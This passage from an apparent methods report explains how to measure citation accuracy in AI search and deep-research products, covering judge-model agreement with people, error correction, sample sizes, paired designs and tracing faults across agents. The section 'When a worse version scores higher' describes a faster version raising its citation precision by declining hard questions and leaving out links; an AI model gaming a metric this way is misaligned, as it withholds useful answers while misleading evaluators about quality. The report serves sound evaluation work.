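Evaluators measure other judges against people, but people are slow. At two minutes per link, one person would need about 145 hours to check 4,340 links, the number in the example below. Entailment models are much faster but often accept only short texts. The one that Mody used read at most 512 tokens at a time, including the claim, so it could miss evidence that came later. Judge models can read whole pages, but some are much stricter than others.

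Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, had three judge models check 11,943 claims from Gemini 2.5 Pro, each citing a YouTube video. The judges read the video's transcript, title and description, and found between 3.7% and 18.7% of the claims unsupported, depending on the judge's strictness. An evaluator who used a strict judge for one version and a lenient one for the other could therefore find a large difference even if both versions cited equally well.

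In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared how a judge model and researchers assessed citations in scientific reports. The table shows how often several judges agreed with people.

| Source | Judge | What the judge read | Agreement with people | Usual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | A quotation | 89–91% | Too strict |
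| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Gemini 3 Flash | Video text | 90–95% | False alarms in one sample |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | GPT-5.2 | Video text | 82–94% | Too strict |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Grok 4.1 Fast | Video text | 80–90% | Too lenient |
| Hwang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Excerpts from papers | 69% (recall), 75% (precision) | Too lenient |

Grok 4.1 Fast was also the judge in Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews. In Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's two samples, it accepted claims that a person had rejected, 14 in one sample and 7 in the other. This suggests the audit's figure of 11% unsupported claims could be too low.

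No judge can always agree with people, because people disagree with each other. The two annotators in *Verifiable by Construction* gave the same verdict on 91% of 70 claims, about as often as they agreed with the judge. Agreement may also depend on expertise. Hwang and colleagues had researchers assess whether the citations supported several claims in each report, then used these assessments to determine which of two reports had better citation recall. Agreement with the judge fell from 63% to 53% when the researchers had written the questions about their own specialties, although with 60 and 75 comparisons this could be chance.

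A practical method is to have a judge model assess every link and have people check a few hundred. Seo and colleagues had three people label 200 examples for each of their five classification tasks. Agreement between the judge and the majority of the labelers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.79 to 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Correcting the judge's errors

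The human sample can also correct the judge's score. A judge's sensitivity is the share of good links that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad links that it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives this formula:

true precision = (share accepted + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. If the slow version's true precision is 85% and the fast version's is 80%, the judge will accept 83.75% of the slow version's links and 80% of the fast version's. The formula recovers the true figures, but the judge's errors shrink the measured gap from five points to 3.75. A smaller gap is harder to detect, so the test would need about 1,650 independent links from each version instead of 900.

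The correction can fail if the judge makes different errors on the two versions. For example, if the fast version's bad links lead to pages that look right but lack one date, the judge may catch only 60% of those links. It would then accept 84% of the fast version's links, and the results would not show the fall in precision. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies such differences as the main risk of sharing one correction between models. People therefore need to check a sample from each version.

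The sample used to check the judge has to contain enough bad links to estimate the judge's specificity, which is the share of bad links it rejects. If precision is 85%, a random sample of 200 links contains only about 30 bad ones, so an estimated specificity of 80% would have a margin of error of 14 percentage points. To get more bad links, the evaluator can add extra links that the judge rejected, as long as the calculation gives each of them less weight.

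### Pages the judge can't read

Evaluators can make good links look bad if they count paywalled pages as failures. Onweller and colleagues tested whether links opened, were on topic and supported the claim, and they counted blocked pages as links that didn't open. Counting unreadable pages separately and reporting a range is more informative. If 72 of 100 links support their claims, 18 don't and 10 are unreadable, precision (the share of links that support their claims) is 80% among the readable pages and between 72% and 82% overall. A faster version that cites more paywalled news sites would have a wider range, but its links wouldn't necessarily be worse.

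Saving each page immediately reduces the risk that it will change before anyone judges it. Sielinski also computed a checksum, a short code derived from the page's text, for each saved copy. Matching checksums show that the text stayed the same, but different ones are harder to interpret because a timestamp or advertisement can change the code. The Runner's World website appeared to change every day in one part of the study, probably for such reasons.

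A company can avoid some of these problems by saving the page its system retrieved. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* describes a method that takes source documents from the system's log instead of downloading them again. But a reader may see a newer version of the page, so the company should also check the live one.

The judge should also see the original page, not just a summary or snippet, because in Mody's tests, links to summaries scored far better against the summaries than against the sources. If the judge reads only the beginning of a long page, it will reject correct links to figures near the end. Software can divide the page into overlapping passages and give the judge the most relevant ones with their headings, but the human check should use the whole page to catch passages the software missed.

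### How many answers the test needs

Suppose the slow version's citation precision is 85%, and a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80% with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If all links were independent, it would need:

links per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 900

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. However, links in one answer tend to succeed or fail together because they come from the same searches. With eight links per answer and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the company has to multiply the number of links by the design effect:

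design effect = 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.4

The evaluator needs to check about 2,170 links, or 270 answers, from each version to detect the fall in citation accuracy reliably. With only 900 links from each, the evaluator would detect it less than half the time.

Treating answers and links from the same question as independent makes results look too precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for such grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test in which many questions shared a passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40–60% too small. To account for grouping, evaluators can calculate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole questions, keeping each question's answers and links together.

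Asking both versions the same questions reduces the number of answers needed. Some questions are hard for any version, and subtracting the two scores on each question removes much of this shared difficulty. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions, which for this example becomes:

questions = 7.85 × (*V* + *N* ÷ *K*) ÷ 0.05²

*V* measures how much the true effect of the faster version varies between questions, *N* is the combined run-to-run noise of the two versions, and *K* is the number of times each version answers each question. The table assumes that *V* is 0.01 (a standard deviation of 10 points) and that *N* is 0.043, half the total variation in the unpaired example.

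| Design | Different questions | Answers in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate questions for each version, one run | 542 | 542 |
| Same questions, one run per version | 167 | 334 |
| Same questions, three runs per version | 77 | 462 |
| Same questions, ten runs per version | 45 | 900 |

If the company runs each question several times, it needs fewer questions but more answers in total. When good questions are plentiful, it learns more per answer by adding questions than by repeating them. It still needs some repeats to measure how much results vary between runs, and more repeats make sense when experts have to write each question.

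*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much these methods can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With separate questions and single runs, two models' scores have to differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing the questions lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many runs as well lowers it to 2–4. The gain for citations could be smaller, because a faster version may affect some questions much more than others.

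An average can hide that kind of variation. In Kaplan's study, one compressed model lost 0.1 points on simple arithmetic word problems but 1.1 on problems with several steps. A search company may find no overall decline while its links for local questions get much worse. But it can't test 20 kinds of question and report only the worst, since about one in 20 would show a statistically significant difference by chance. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that calculates sample sizes and corrects for the number of comparisons.

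A test that finds no significant difference doesn't establish that the versions are equally good, because it may have been too small to detect a difference. Kaplan chose in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, and called two versions equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference fell within that limit. With a limit of two points, a search company would need more than 1,000 questions for the single-run paired test.

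### When a worse version scores higher

A fast version can raise its citation precision by making fewer claims, declining hard questions or leaving out links.

| | Slow version | Fast version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions asked | 100 | 100 |
| Questions declined | 0 | 20 |
| Claims | 1,000 | 480 |
| Claims with a link | 800 | 240 |
| Claims that their link supports | 680 | 216 |
| Citation precision | 85% | 90% |
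| Citation recall | 68% | 45% |
| Supported claims per question asked | 6.8 | 2.2 |

The fast version has better precision, but it gives users less than a third as many claims they can check. The 20 questions it declined may also have been the hardest. If 582 of the slow version's 640 links on the other 80 questions were good, its precision on those questions was 91%, and the fast version's advantage came entirely from declining questions.

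In Onweller and colleagues' results, for example, the linked pages supported 51% of the claims from Pixtral Large, an open model, and 48% of those from GPT-5.4. But Pixtral Large produced a cited report for only 17% of its questions, while GPT-5.4 did so every time.

An evaluator should report recall, claims without links and refusals alongside precision. Refusing may be the best response when no page has the answer. Refusals can also be hard to identify. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a judge model and a person agreed on 84 of 100 responses to unanswerable questions. In 10 of the other 16, the judge model labeled the response a refusal and the person did not.

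Evaluators also need a rule for answers that make no claims, because precision and recall are undefined for them. Mody left these answers out of the rates of unsupported claims. This made little difference because there were only two among 976 answers, but it could matter a great deal for a product that often declines to answer.

### Finding the step that caused the fault

If the fast version cites worse, the company can undo one time-saving measure at a time and repeat the test. Some measures have to be tested together. In the Harbour Street example, the final check needs the full page, so an engineer who restored only the check might decide it was useless. Testing all four combinations of opening pages and checking claims would show that the check works only when the page is opened.

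The company can also save the results of one search and have both versions write their answers from them. If the difference in precision disappears, the search probably caused it. If it remains, the cause is more likely how the versions read the pages, write the answer or attach the links.

Deep research is harder to diagnose because several agents pass information to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, from August 2026, describes a way to trace unsupported sentences from three open research systems back to the agent that introduced them. The method starts with the agent that wrote the final report. If that agent accurately repeated what another agent gave it, the method checks that other agent next, and it stops when it reaches an agent that received good evidence and made the mistake itself.

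It also sorts mistakes into four types. An agent can state something its material doesn't support, rely on material that had no citation, omit the citation, or cite only some of the necessary sources. The type of mistake can suggest how to fix it. For example, a missing citation may need better instructions, while an invented figure may need a stronger model or a check.

In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. But the orchestrator made mistakes in 31% of its sampled sentences, compared with 71% for the researcher agent, which writes notes from the search results. Many of the researcher's mistakes never reached the report, so an engineer who looked only at each agent's error rate would have started by fixing the researcher instead of the orchestrator.

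The researchers then changed one thing at a time in AI-Q. Giving the orchestrator original snippets instead of the researcher agent's notes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling it not to use uncited information had a similar effect on recall and raised precision to 91.0%. These results are promising but uncertain, because the test had 50 questions and the standard errors for recall were 3 to 4 points.

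The tracing is also imperfect. Its verdicts matched people's on 76% of 50 sentences, and the figures for where errors begin come from only 20 research questions. To study the effect of speed, a company would have to trace errors in both the faster and slower versions and see where the faster version's additional errors begin. If they begin with a searcher that now uses a smaller model, restoring the larger model there would test whether the smaller one causes them.

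### Monitoring a product from outside

An outsider can run most of the paired test on any product that offers a fast and a slow mode. They can time both modes from a screen recording and take the claims and links from the answers. Some products also include their searches in the data they send to the browser. The test can show that the fast mode cites worse, but not why, since the modes may use different models.

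Developer tools allow a more controlled test, because an outsider can often keep the model the same and change only its reasoning effort or the number of searches. But the result may not apply to the consumer product, which may use different instructions, indexes and checks.

To detect the effect of an update, outsiders need answers from before it. They could ask the same 170 or so questions every month and save the answers and cited pages. When a company changes its fast mode, an unchanged slow mode can serve as a comparison. If the fast mode's precision falls from 85% to 78% while the slow mode's falls from 88% to 86%, two points of the fast mode's decline may come from changes in the web or the search index. The other five points are better evidence that the update lowered precision.

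*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts Kaplan's paired design to the related task of detecting changes in a model's behavior. A judge model can change as well, so the evaluator should use the same version throughout or have the new version judge the old answers again. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, weekly testing would produce two or three a year even if nothing changed, so an evaluator who gets a surprising result should repeat the test with new questions before blaming an update.

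Outsiders usually can't see the text the model received, whether the product used stored results, or which checks it skipped. For them to find out why citations got worse, a company would have to publish the searches, opened pages and text behind a sample of answers, and say exactly which settings it changed. It would also have to report latency, precision, recall, unlinked claims and refusals for both versions, along with margins of error and how well the judge agrees with people. If it kept the old version available for a few weeks after each update, outsiders could run the paired test themselves.
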